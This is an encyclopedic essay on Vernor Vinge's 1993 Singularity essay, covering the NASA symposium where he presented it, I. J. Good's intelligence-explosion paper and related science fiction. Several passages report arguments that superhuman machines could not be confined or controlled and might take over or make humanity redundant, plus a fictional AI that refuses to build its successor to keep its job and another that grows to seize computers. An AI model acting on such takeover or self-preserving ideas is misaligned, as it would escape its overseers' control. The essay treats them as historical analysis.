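# Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity"

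## The essay and the NASA symposium of March 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* (1993) is a short essay by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge opens the abstract by predicting that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era will end shortly after. He called this event the Singularity. He presented the idea on 30 March 1993 at a small symposium near Cleveland, Ohio, where much of the audience worked for NASA.

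In the abstract, Vinge then asks whether people can avoid such progress and, if not, whether they can guide events so that they survive. He thinks they almost certainly can't avoid it if superhuman intelligence is possible. He is much less sure whether they can guide events well enough to survive, despite the essay's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era."

### Vernor Vinge

Vinge (pronounced VIN-jee) came from a family of geographers. His father taught geography at Michigan State University, and his parents wrote two books together. Vinge received a degree in mathematics from Michigan State in 1966 and a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University in 1972 and moved to computer science after he started "playing with real computers", as he told The New York Times. The newspaper's obituary,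 *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (Sandomir, 2024), gives the fullest account of his life. The byline of the 1993 essay still lists him in the Department of Mathematical Sciences.

By then he had been publishing fiction for almost thirty years. His first story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine New Worlds in 1965, while he was still a student. He became well known with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a virtual world, which grew out of his job teaching networks and operating systems. In the late 1970s he was using Talk, an early form of instant messaging, when he and a stranger on the system tried to work out each other's names. Vinge finally gave up and said he had to go, claiming to be a personality simulator that would give itself away if it kept talking. Afterwards, Sandomir reports, he realised that he had just lived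 through a science fiction story. The essay reflects the same background, treating computer networks as seriously as artificial intelligence.

Vinge already had a high reputation when he spoke in Ohio. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set in a galaxy full of superhuman minds, shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, with a novel by Connie Willis, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. He later won four more Hugos. He left the university in 2000 to write full-time and died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024.

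In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge listed a January 1983 column in the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the concept of the Singularity in print. The obituary in the trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), mistakenly credits the 1993 essay, published ten years later, with introducing the concept. Vinge set out the argument at length in that essay.

### The Vision-21 group and its symposium

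The invitation came from Vision-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland (now the Glenn Research Center). In NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of the symposium, Marc Millis of Lewis explained the group's purpose using the "S-curve" of a successful technology. Early effort brings little progress, then a breakthrough brings a great deal, and finally the technology reaches its physical limits and further effort brings hardly any. An organisation that has mastered the old technology tends to keep refining it, and someone else develops the new one. Steamships, for example, did not come from perfecting sails and rigging. Millis wanted a place inside Lewis where people could discuss the next technology before they had the firm information that a formal project proposal requires. He conceded that the group had not yet produced a breakthrough.

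Vinge also wrote about technological progress. In Millis's account, each curve flattens and human engineers then have to find the next one. Vinge instead forecast that minds better than ours would take over the search and go on to create still better minds in less and less time.

The group had held one symposium before, in April 1990, under the title "Space Travel for the Next Millennium". Its tone was speculative. *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids* (Sercel, 1990), for example, speculates about human industry in space in the second half of the twenty-first century. For the second meeting the organisers turned to computers. Their call for papers, *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992), went out on 11 November 1992 on Usenet, the discussion network of the early Internet. It promised "speculative concepts in science, technology, and advanced thinking", with a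 particular interest in what cyberspace and virtual reality could do for space propulsion, power and communication. Anyone could send a one-page abstract, and the organisers welcomed ideas that others might consider unconventional.

That first announcement already listed Vinge, as the author of *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and Richard Voss, who worked on fractal geometry at IBM. Chen (1992) posted a second call in *CONF* on December 31. By then, Voss had dropped out and Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, had joined. The symposium's title now included "Virtual Reality", though the printed proceedings omitted it. Registration cost $120, or $175 after mid-February. Neither announcement mentions artificial intelligence or the end of the human era. Someone who relied on them would have expected talks on virtual reality, robots and Mars.

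The symposium took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, a suburb of Cleveland. (NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), puts it at the research center itself, but the foreword to the proceedings and the first call for papers both name the hotel.) The committee had looked for keynote speakers with major contributions in two different fields, and it chose four:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had also been among the first to propose tethers for moving spacecraft between orbits.
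- Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center studied Mars and worked on telepresence, the remote control of a robot through its own cameras and sensors. Her team had just driven an underwater vehicle beneath the ice of an Antarctic lake, as practice for Mars.
- Myron Krueger worked on both the science and the art of virtual reality.
- Vinge qualified as a mathematician and computer scientist who was also a well-known novelist.

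The organisers invited Vinge partly because of his fiction. The thirteen contributed papers in the proceedings cover subjects as varied as a simulator for rocket engines, a scheme for surveying and eventually colonising the Milky Way, and "utility fog", a proposed universal physical substance.

The symposium was small. The list of attendees in NASA's proceedings has 75 names, but it starts at the letter D and omits Sheila Bailey, the general chairman, so the part from A to C is probably missing. With those names, the total may have been around ninety. Of the 75, 35 gave the Lewis center as their employer, and another ten worked for two of its contractors, Sverdrup Technology and Analex. The others included a few academics, staff from other NASA centers, the editor of a virtual reality newsletter and two visitors from Thunder Bay, Ontario. Stoker's workshop on Mars drew only eleven people,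 nine of them from NASA or its contractors. Most of them knew about power systems and propulsion, so they talked mainly about how robots might assemble a power plant on Mars.

The Aerospace Technology Directorate at NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored the symposium with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and in December 1993 NASA printed Vinge's text as the first of the featured papers in its Conference Publication 10129. Vinge had been invited to give a talk, not to write a study of machine intelligence that the agency meant to act on, and neither the foreword nor the committee's remarks endorse his forecast. NASA's publication of the essay shows that a group of engineers thought Vinge worth hearing, but it is not evidence for the date he predicted. The organisers wanted speculation. Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, complained in his introduction that researchers were under pressure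 to put a product on the market within three years, and wrote that "visionaries are an endangered species". The symposium's stated purpose was to stimulate thinking about the exploration and development of space over the next thousand years, a far longer period than the thirty years of Vinge's forecast.

### The four parts of the essay

The essay fills twelve pages of the proceedings, including the abstract and two pages of sources. Vinge argues from analogies, rough estimates of computing power and fiction, without equations or data. Nine of his thirty numbered sources are novels or short fiction, including two of his own. In another entry, he asks for help finding where he had heard an idea he remembered from the 1960s.

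In the first part, "What is The Singularity?", Vinge forecasts the creation of superhuman intelligence, meaning intelligence greater than any human's. He sees four ways it might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in a person closely joined to a computer, or in a person whose brain biologists have improved. He calls the creation of such an intelligence the Singularity, a point at which our models of the future stop working. The time that follows is the Post-Human era, in which humans no longer drive events. Vinge also gives his dates for the Singularity, credits earlier thinkers and describes the symptoms he expected as it approached, such as automation taking over higher and higher levels of work.

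In the second part, "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", Vinge first considers that the Singularity may never happen, either because machines cannot think or because the brain is a far more powerful computer than most engineers suppose. If it can happen, he argues, competition between nations and companies will make it happen, even if laws forbid it. He then considers whether people could confine a superhuman machine or control it with built-in rules, concludes that neither would work, and discusses what might happen to humans afterwards.

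The third part is about intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellect with computers, networks, interfaces or biology rather than building a separate artificial mind. Vinge thought this was very likely the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He also thought that engineers were developing IA without noticing. Much of this part lists research projects, some of them modest, including chess tournaments that admit teams of a human and a computer, software that helps a committee keep to the point, and connections between nerves and silicon for artificial limbs. He had hoped to find a safer way forward in IA, but admits that he did not clearly find one.

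The last part, "Strong Superhumanity and the Best We Can Ask for", supposes that everything goes as well as anyone could wish. Strong superhumanity is Vinge's term for a mind that is qualitatively better than a human one, not just faster. People might become such minds and live as long as the universe allows. Vinge found even this outcome disturbing, because minds that grow without limit and can copy and merge parts of themselves would no longer be persons in the usual sense.

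### Vinge's workshop session

Each keynote speaker also led an informal discussion. Vinge led his on the day of his talk, and Tim Sarver-Verhey of the Lewis center took notes. The notes, titled "Interaction with Vernor Vinge", take up less than a page in NASA's proceedings and have very little to do with the end of the human era.

The first topic was sculpture. Rob Fisher, an engineer and artist at Carnegie Mellon, used computers to design very large pieces for public buildings. For one of them, a group of 80-foot figures for the roof of a theatre in a science center, he started from a computer simulation of crystal growth. Fisher described his use of solids modelling, in which the computer holds a full three-dimensional description of an object, and distinguished it from the ordinary use of computers in commercial art. He offered it as an example of the partnership between human and machine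 that Vinge had described in his talk. Vinge agreed and mentioned similar work by others. The essay also includes this idea, as one of its IA projects is to combine a computer's ability to generate images with the artist's judgement of them.

Sarver-Verhey and Peter Michaels, also of Lewis, then cited the Internet as a sign that a close relationship with computers had already begun. Some of those present saw a risk that the general public would be left without access as universities, government and industry came to depend on the networks. Vinge and Michaels replied that the public's access and influence were growing, and pointed to the Cleveland Freenet, a local community network.

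Judging by these notes, which are brief and may be incomplete, nobody pressed Vinge on his thirty-year forecast or on what would happen to people afterwards. Everything they record concerns intelligence amplification, the part of his argument closest to the symposium's advertised theme. Landis also chaired a panel discussion with all four speakers. Much of it was about virtual reality and how the United States funds research, though it included an exchange on whether a faster mind is a smarter one. At the end, Landis asked each speaker for a technological wish. Vinge wanted a cheap way to lift cargo into low Earth orbit, and remarked that this was out of keeping with everything else they had said.

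Moravec's session on 31 March, "Pigs in Cyberspace", included the long argument about machines that surpass people. Millis, who took notes at the session, recorded that Vinge had named this point the "Technological Singularity" in his talk the day before.

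## Von Neumann's remark and I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

Vinge did not claim to be the first to foresee the Singularity, and his essay quotes passages by two scientists who had written about it earlier. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, and the word "singularity" comes from that passage. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design still better ones, and his passage contains most of the argument.

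### Ulam's tribute to von Neumann

Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Budapest-born mathematician who created game theory, worked on the mathematical foundations of quantum theory and later turned to computers. After his death, the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a friend of 25 years, to write about his life and work. In a letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The society's *Bulletin* printed the tribute in May 1958.

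Ulam (1958) reports von Neumann's famous remark in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in a passage about his friend's conversation. He has just quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science. Another conversation, he writes, centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. Humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark takes up one sentence, and the next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

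Ulam gives no date for the event and no cause apart from the acceleration. He also doesn't say when the conversation took place or who else was there. He puts the earlier worry about science in quotation marks but not the sentence about the singularity, so it's unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or his own. Vinge notes that Ulam was paraphrasing, but also writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which goes slightly further than the text supports.

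Both men would have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity". In mathematics it is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero. As x approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, and from the negative side it approaches zero. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close x stays to zero. If they used the term in this sense, the image is of a point where prediction fails, and not simply of growth that becomes infinite.

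The phrase "essential singularity" may be Ulam's own. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. "Analytic continuation" is certainly Ulam's phrase, and it fits well with "essential singularity", because a function cannot be continued into one.

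Vinge thought that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". This is the natural reading, because the remark mentions only technology and ways of life. Ulam discusses von Neumann's planned theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system three pages later, but doesn't connect them with the singularity. Given those interests, von Neumann could well have been thinking about machine minds. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", an idea for which he cited the biologist Gunther Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969).

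Ulam's sentence therefore shows that one or two very able mathematicians had discussed a break in human history caused by technology, but it contains no argument that the break will come. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was also mixed. Ulam recalls that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but that after it he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately.

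### Good's argument

Irving John Good (1916–2009) worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of talks Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, and it appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*. It begins with a sentence that Vinge did not quote: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

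Good doesn't explain the sentence immediately, but a few pages later he writes that such a machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those that machines would cause. The programmer Jeff Kaufman reread the paper in November 2026, and in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Kaufman, 2026) he takes Good to have feared that people would kill themselves off without the machine's help. That seems to me the right way to read the two passages together, though Good never names the danger in them.

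Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good argues that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

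The technology site Gizmodo calls this a "simple and elegant proof". The first step follows from the definition, because a machine better than every human at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines, and so can produce designs that no human could. The explosion also requires that improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that the process stalls. Good doesn't argue for that in the paragraph, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

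One of the two objections Good answers came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gives no basis for the figure. Vinge makes much the same inference in 1993, when he writes that if machines can equal humans, there is "little doubt" that people can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards.

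The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself, gradually and "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment.

Good also tried to estimate the machine's monetary value. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might do enormous harm instead of enormous good. He mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

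Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. When Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993, less than eight years of the century remained. Vinge evidently disagreed with it, since he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005.

### How Good expected people to build it

Most of Good's paper is about the brain, memory and meaning. Good did not promise a blueprint, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network with access to an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

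Good roughly compared computers with the brain. He thought computers would probably come to send pulses about a million times faster than neurons do, but by his figures the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at the same time. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" too, with millions of units operating at once. He wasn't certain, because the brain may need many of its neurons only to make up for the unreliability of others, and a machine with reliable parts could do without them.

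Wiring so many units together looked difficult, so Good suggested giving each one a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the closer the tuning, the stronger the connection. The machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Each time a connection helped activate a neuron, it would have a small chance of moving up one step in strength, and a connection that went unused for a while would have a small chance of moving down. Good wanted these chances to be small because the machine would be useless if the strengths changed too quickly.

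To explain how such a network could hold ideas, Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that the brain represents things by "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups called subassemblies, which several assemblies can share. On his account, memory works through this overlap, because activity in some subassemblies helps activate the assemblies that contain them.

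Language was central to the plan. A machine that could handle ordinary language would let its instructor teach it quickly, and later it could teach the instructor. It would also have to store meanings and not just wordings. Good illustrated this with invented numbers. If people can express each proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need 10,000 links (100 times 100) to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one.

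Much of Good's design has held up better than his predicted date. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware and are very good with language, though they don't use the radios he proposed. Their developers use reinforcement, but the systems first learn from enormous amounts of text, which is not much like teaching a child. Good's success with the design doesn't show that he was right about an intelligence explosion, but Kaufman finds that claim increasingly relevant too. He points to progress in automating AI research and to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027.

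Good also wrote that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, people and computers working very closely together might achieve the best intellectual feats, an idea Vinge would later develop much further. Good's example was a chess player who supplied the imagination while a computer supplied speed and accuracy. He expected such partnerships to attract large grants by about 1980. Vinge, who proposed admitting human-computer teams to chess tournaments, doesn't credit Good with this idea.

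### What Vinge quoted and what he left out

Vinge's quotation joins two passages from Good's paper with an ellipsis. The first, on page 33, runs from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine to the condition that the machine be docile. The second, on page 78, is the forecast for the twentieth century.

The first sentence Vinge omits is "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." Good then adds that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". This would have been a strong endorsement for Vinge, a novelist addressing engineers, who suggests immediately after discussing Good that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea. The omitted text also includes Good's remarks on the uncertain sign and the redundant human race, and his entire neural design.

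Vinge made another unmarked cut, ending the forecast with a full stop after "the last invention that man need make". In Good's paper the sentence continues, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'" Good then writes, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." That sentence comes closer than anything else in the paper to Vinge's own claim that our models of the future will stop working, but Vinge's essay omits it.

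Vinge also cut Good's references for the intelligence explosion from the quotation without marking the omission. One of them is a book review that Good published in 1951, so Good traced the idea back to at least that year, while Vinge places it in the 1960s.

Like Vinge, others have quoted little of Good's paper. Kaufman had only ever seen people cite it for the one paragraph. In 2005, Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, issued a three-page reprint of the 58-page original, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

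### Whether Vinge's complaint is fair

Vinge writes that Good "captured the essence of the runaway, but does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argues that people could not use such a machine as a "tool", just as rabbits, robins and chimpanzees can't use people as theirs. He later describes the engineer Eric Drexler's plan for confining superhuman machines as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", which implies that Good had shown none.

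That second remark is unfair, because Good made the benefit depend on the machine's docility, allowed that its value might be negative and wrote that people would fear such machines as well as respect them. He also does not call the machine a tool in the passage Vinge quotes. Vinge knew, too, that Good had thought about how superior minds should treat inferior ones, because he discusses Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", a moral rule on that subject.

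Vinge's main complaint is that Good didn't pursue the consequences, and this is largely correct. Good gives human redundancy half a sentence. When he sets out the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, he never asks what would make it docile or what would happen if it were not. The condition is strange in any case, because a machine willing to tell people how to control it is already cooperating. When Good repeats in his conclusions that the machine will be the last invention people need to make, he leaves the condition out.

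Vinge's comparison with rabbits is weaker than his criticism of Good. It vividly shows how far apart the two kinds of mind would be, but rabbits did not design humans, and a machine's designers have at least some influence over its goals. The comparison doesn't settle the real disagreement, which is whether they would have enough influence.

Good later moved towards Vinge's view. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat quotes a biographical statement that Good wrote in the third person in 1998. In it, Good said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his paper. He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Vinge had given the same reason five years earlier for thinking that nobody could prevent the Singularity.

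## Science fiction and the 1983 Omni column

Vinge wrote his first story about raising intelligence by technology in 1962. In the 1993 essay, he describes how the idea affected "hard" science fiction writers, who try to keep their stories scientifically plausible. Their job was to work out what technology might do, and more and more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in a January 1983 Omni column that was partly about this problem.

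### Stapledon, Anderson and Alfvén

In *Star Maker* (1937), by the British novelist Olaf Stapledon, a man's mind leaves the Earth, joins with the minds of other species and travels through the history of the cosmos. Vinge cites the book as an example from the time when writers could set such fantasies millions of years in the future. He loved stories on this scale, but he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that they clashed with his liking for hard science fiction. Interstellar and even interplanetary empires now seemed likely to come after the human era. This saddened him because neither he nor his readers were post-human.

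Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die", published in the magazine If in March 1962, features a human brain linked to a computer. In the reading list for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) calls it the earliest story he knows of about amplifying intelligence in this way. In the 1993 essay, he cites it as an example of science fiction's long-standing dream of connecting brains directly to computers, and lists possible research projects based on that dream.

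The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) under the pen name Olof Johannesson. He wrote it as a history told from a future in which computers have taken over running society. A 1969 American paperback was titled *The End of Man?* In a 2005 talk, Vinge listed the book beside Good's paper as reading on what might happen if artificial intelligence research succeeds. Good had explained how machines might surpass people but said very little about life afterwards, which was Alfvén's subject.

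### "Bookworm, Run!"

In his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He described the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he decided to write the chimpanzee story first and save the important one, with a human hero, until he was famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and printed it in March 1966.

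The hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whose brain is connected to a powerful computer by a secret new kind of wireless link that passes through solid rock. He is bright, lazy and fond of adventure stories, with the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. Because someone has left a cable connected, he can also reach the computer that holds all the American government's files, and he copies everything in it, about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Much of this is secret, so he runs away, afraid that the army will kill him for knowing it. In less than six hours he escapes from an underground base in Michigan, crashes a light aircraft, evades a large force of soldiers and finds a Soviet spy whom the army had missed. The soldiers catch him only because he travels more than about fifteen miles from his computer, where the delay in the signals between it and his brain makes him incoherent.

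The last pages contain much of the 1993 essay's argument. Norman's scientist, Dunbar, wants to try the technique on people. The general in charge, Pederson, wants to ban it, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He fears "the death or domestication of the entire human race" if the first person treated is even slightly unstable. Then an aide reports that the Soviet Union has wired a dog into a computer and that one of its leaders plans to use the method on himself. Pederson concludes that nobody can really suppress an invention and that his own side must get there first. He also sees that this invention increases the capacity to invent, an early version of the idea Vinge later called the runaway.

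Vinge had therefore held the main ideas since his teens. The plot isn't evidence that competition would defeat a ban, because Vinge gave Pederson a rival who was already close to success and no way to negotiate with him. The ideas were not all his own. In the *Collected Stories*, Vinge says he came to see his outlook in the 1960s as a product of other people's thinking. He names the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had written about partnership between people and computers, and Good.

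### Campbell's letter

Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but he once tried "something similar", and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a common version of the anecdote, Campbell turns down the sequel itself. The blogger James Wallace Harris repeats that version from an essay by the writer Ted Chiang in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025).

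Characters with superhuman intelligence are hard to write because an author has to think of everything a character thinks. A novelist who plays chess badly can write that the heroine wins, and can even copy her moves from a game between two grandmasters. But if the heroine is more intelligent than any human, the novelist has nobody to copy from, and can say that she had a brilliant idea but not what it was.

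Vinge concluded from the letter that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage or show them as children or in disguise. He added that such a character could be senile, as in one episode of the television comedy *Quark*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* lists other ways around the problem. Authors can show the effect of higher intelligence on animals, as in "Bookworm, Run!", or on people of low intelligence, as Anderson did in *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). They can also tell the story through people the change has left behind.

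Harris thinks Campbell's objection was silly. Campbell himself had published many stories about superhuman minds, including A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, and writers described space travel long before anyone had done it. Harris also points to Charlie Gordon in "Flowers for Algernon", who becomes a genius after an operation and remains entirely believable. These examples show that Campbell's claim was too sweeping. Writers can portray characters cleverer than themselves, partly because they can spend a week on a remark that a character makes in a second. But Harris himself says that Charlie only reaches the upper limit of human ability, and Vinge was worried about minds beyond that limit. For those, Harris offers slight improvements on human traits and dismisses more radical changes as comic-book ideas.

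Vinge then applied the lesson outside fiction. He writes that he had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". As a comparison, he says that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. This claim is broader than Campbell's because it concerns what anyone can foresee, and an author's difficulty with one character only weakly supports it. A forecaster may need much less than a novelist, who has to supply the character's thoughts.

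### "True Names"

Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) has both an artificial mind and amplified human ones. Its hackers face the Mailman, a mysterious figure who is gathering power over the world's computers and who answers messages only after long delays. The Mailman turns out to be a program that a government project abandoned and that has kept growing by itself. It needs the delays because it can't imitate a person in real time. To defeat it, two of the hackers take over so much computing power that their minds briefly become superhuman.

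Vinge argued in the essay that people probably can't create a mind equal to a human one until they have hardware as powerful as a human brain. He allowed a far-fetched exception for a mind that runs on weaker hardware and is "literally slow", and cited *True Names*, in which the Mailman is slow.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword to the novella. University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, a radio talk by Krešo Josić, quotes Minsky's warning about programs designed "to make themselves grow increasingly powerful", which he called the ultimate risk. Minsky also feared that people, who rarely know exactly what they want, would give machines careless instructions.

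### The panel of August 1982

Minsky was also at the meeting where Vinge, by his own account, first thought of the word "singularity". In a January 2001 interview in Locus magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge said this happened in 1982 "on a scientific panel". He had been thinking that if people ever built a machine of human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. Humans would no longer provide the creative impetus, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

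Vinge told Blaschke that the meeting was AAAI-82, the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. RankDBLP, a computer science publication index, lists the proceedings under Pittsburgh, 18–20 August 1982. Vinge said in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge* that the panel included the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. He thought the comparison with a black hole had probably occurred to him while he was speaking.

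Vinge first met Hans Moravec, later a fellow speaker in Ohio, at the same conference. In a 2008 interview included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said that people taking part in the change would still understand it, because they would become more intelligent as it went on, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

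These are all Vinge's own recollections, recorded about twenty years later or more. They are plausible and agree on the year and the kind of meeting, but the first firm date for the word in his sense is January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the Omni column as its earliest citation, and the search for an earlier one continues.

Vinge appears to have been the first to use "singularity" for the creation of minds greater than human, though Ulam had used "essential singularity" in print in 1958 for a break in history caused by technology. Vinge told Lightspeed that the term was probably his only special contribution to the panel. He seems to have taken it from physics rather than from Ulam, since in the Locus interview he mentions Ulam's tribute only when describing his search for precursors for his NASA talk.

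### The Omni column

Omni was a popular magazine that mixed science with science fiction. Vinge's piece, about 900 words long, appeared in its opinion column, "First Word". He predicted that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

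Vinge's comparison draws on two features of a black hole. One is the singularity, the point at the centre where, according to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter becomes infinitely dense and the equations stop giving usable answers. The other is the event horizon, a boundary around the singularity from within which not even light can escape. The column refers to the centre, which suits Vinge's idea that existing models will fail. His later explanations rely more on the horizon. He told Lightspeed that only a few types of information can come out of a black hole, and he told Orban that he believed more strongly than most people that nobody could see beyond the "event horizon".

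The horizon also fits Moravec's objection. In general relativity, a traveller notices nothing special when crossing the horizon of a very large black hole, but nobody outside ever hears from the traveller again. People who became more intelligent along with their machines might likewise understand each step, while people who had not could not understand the result. Vinge came to accept much of this. He told Orban that his claim about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

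The comparison describes what the future would be like if people created greater intelligences, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

Vinge believes that the singularity already "haunts" a number of science fiction writers, because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. An author who wants to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, he writes, "needs a nuclear war in between." If progress continues, superhuman minds will arrive within the century, and the author will be unable to portray their world. A war would set technology back far enough for people to remain in charge of events.

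The word "needs" is too strong, because it assumes that superhuman intelligence is possible, that people would create it within a hundred years and that only a disaster could stop them. Vinge later described other possibilities. The 1993 essay includes a peaceful future in which computer hardware stops improving and no machine wakes up. In his conversation with Blaschke, he described a huge disaster as only one of several "obvious work-arounds" for a writer. Another was the device he had used in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature prevent superhuman intelligence in some regions of the galaxy.

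### "Blood Music", "Marooned in Realtime" and "The Gentle Seduction"

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in Analog in June 1983, five months after the column, and Bear expanded it into a novel in 1985. In the story, a researcher makes some of his own blood cells intelligent and injects them into himself. They multiply, redesign his body and begin to spread to other people. Vinge cited the story because it shows enormous changes happening in a matter of hours. In 2005 he used it as his example of a hard takeoff, a transition that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and gives no obvious warning. The story also shows superhuman intelligence arising from biology, without anyone building a thinking computer.

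Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* ran in Analog from May to August 1986 and was published as a book the same year. Its characters have devices that enclose them in a field where time stops, so they can skip thousands or millions of years. They come out to find nobody else on Earth, and one of them is murdered. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes, Vinge implies that the rest of humanity went through the Singularity while these people were in stasis. He never shows the event or the minds that came out of it, applying Campbell's lesson to a whole civilisation. Because the characters missed the change, they are ordinary enough for a reader to follow. They can only guess at what happened, and Vinge makes this event, which he could not describe himself, the novel's larger mystery.

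Marc Stiegler, a software developer who also wrote science fiction, took the opposite approach in "The Gentle Seduction", published in Analog in April 1989. The story follows an ordinary woman through the Singularity. She accepts new technology in small, attractive steps, beginning with a pill that repairs her back and later including a computer inside her head, and by the end she is far beyond human. Many other people can't cope with the transition. Her firm sense of who she is helps humanity through its first meeting with an alien mind. She experiences the Singularity much as Moravec expected to, from the inside and without a sudden break.

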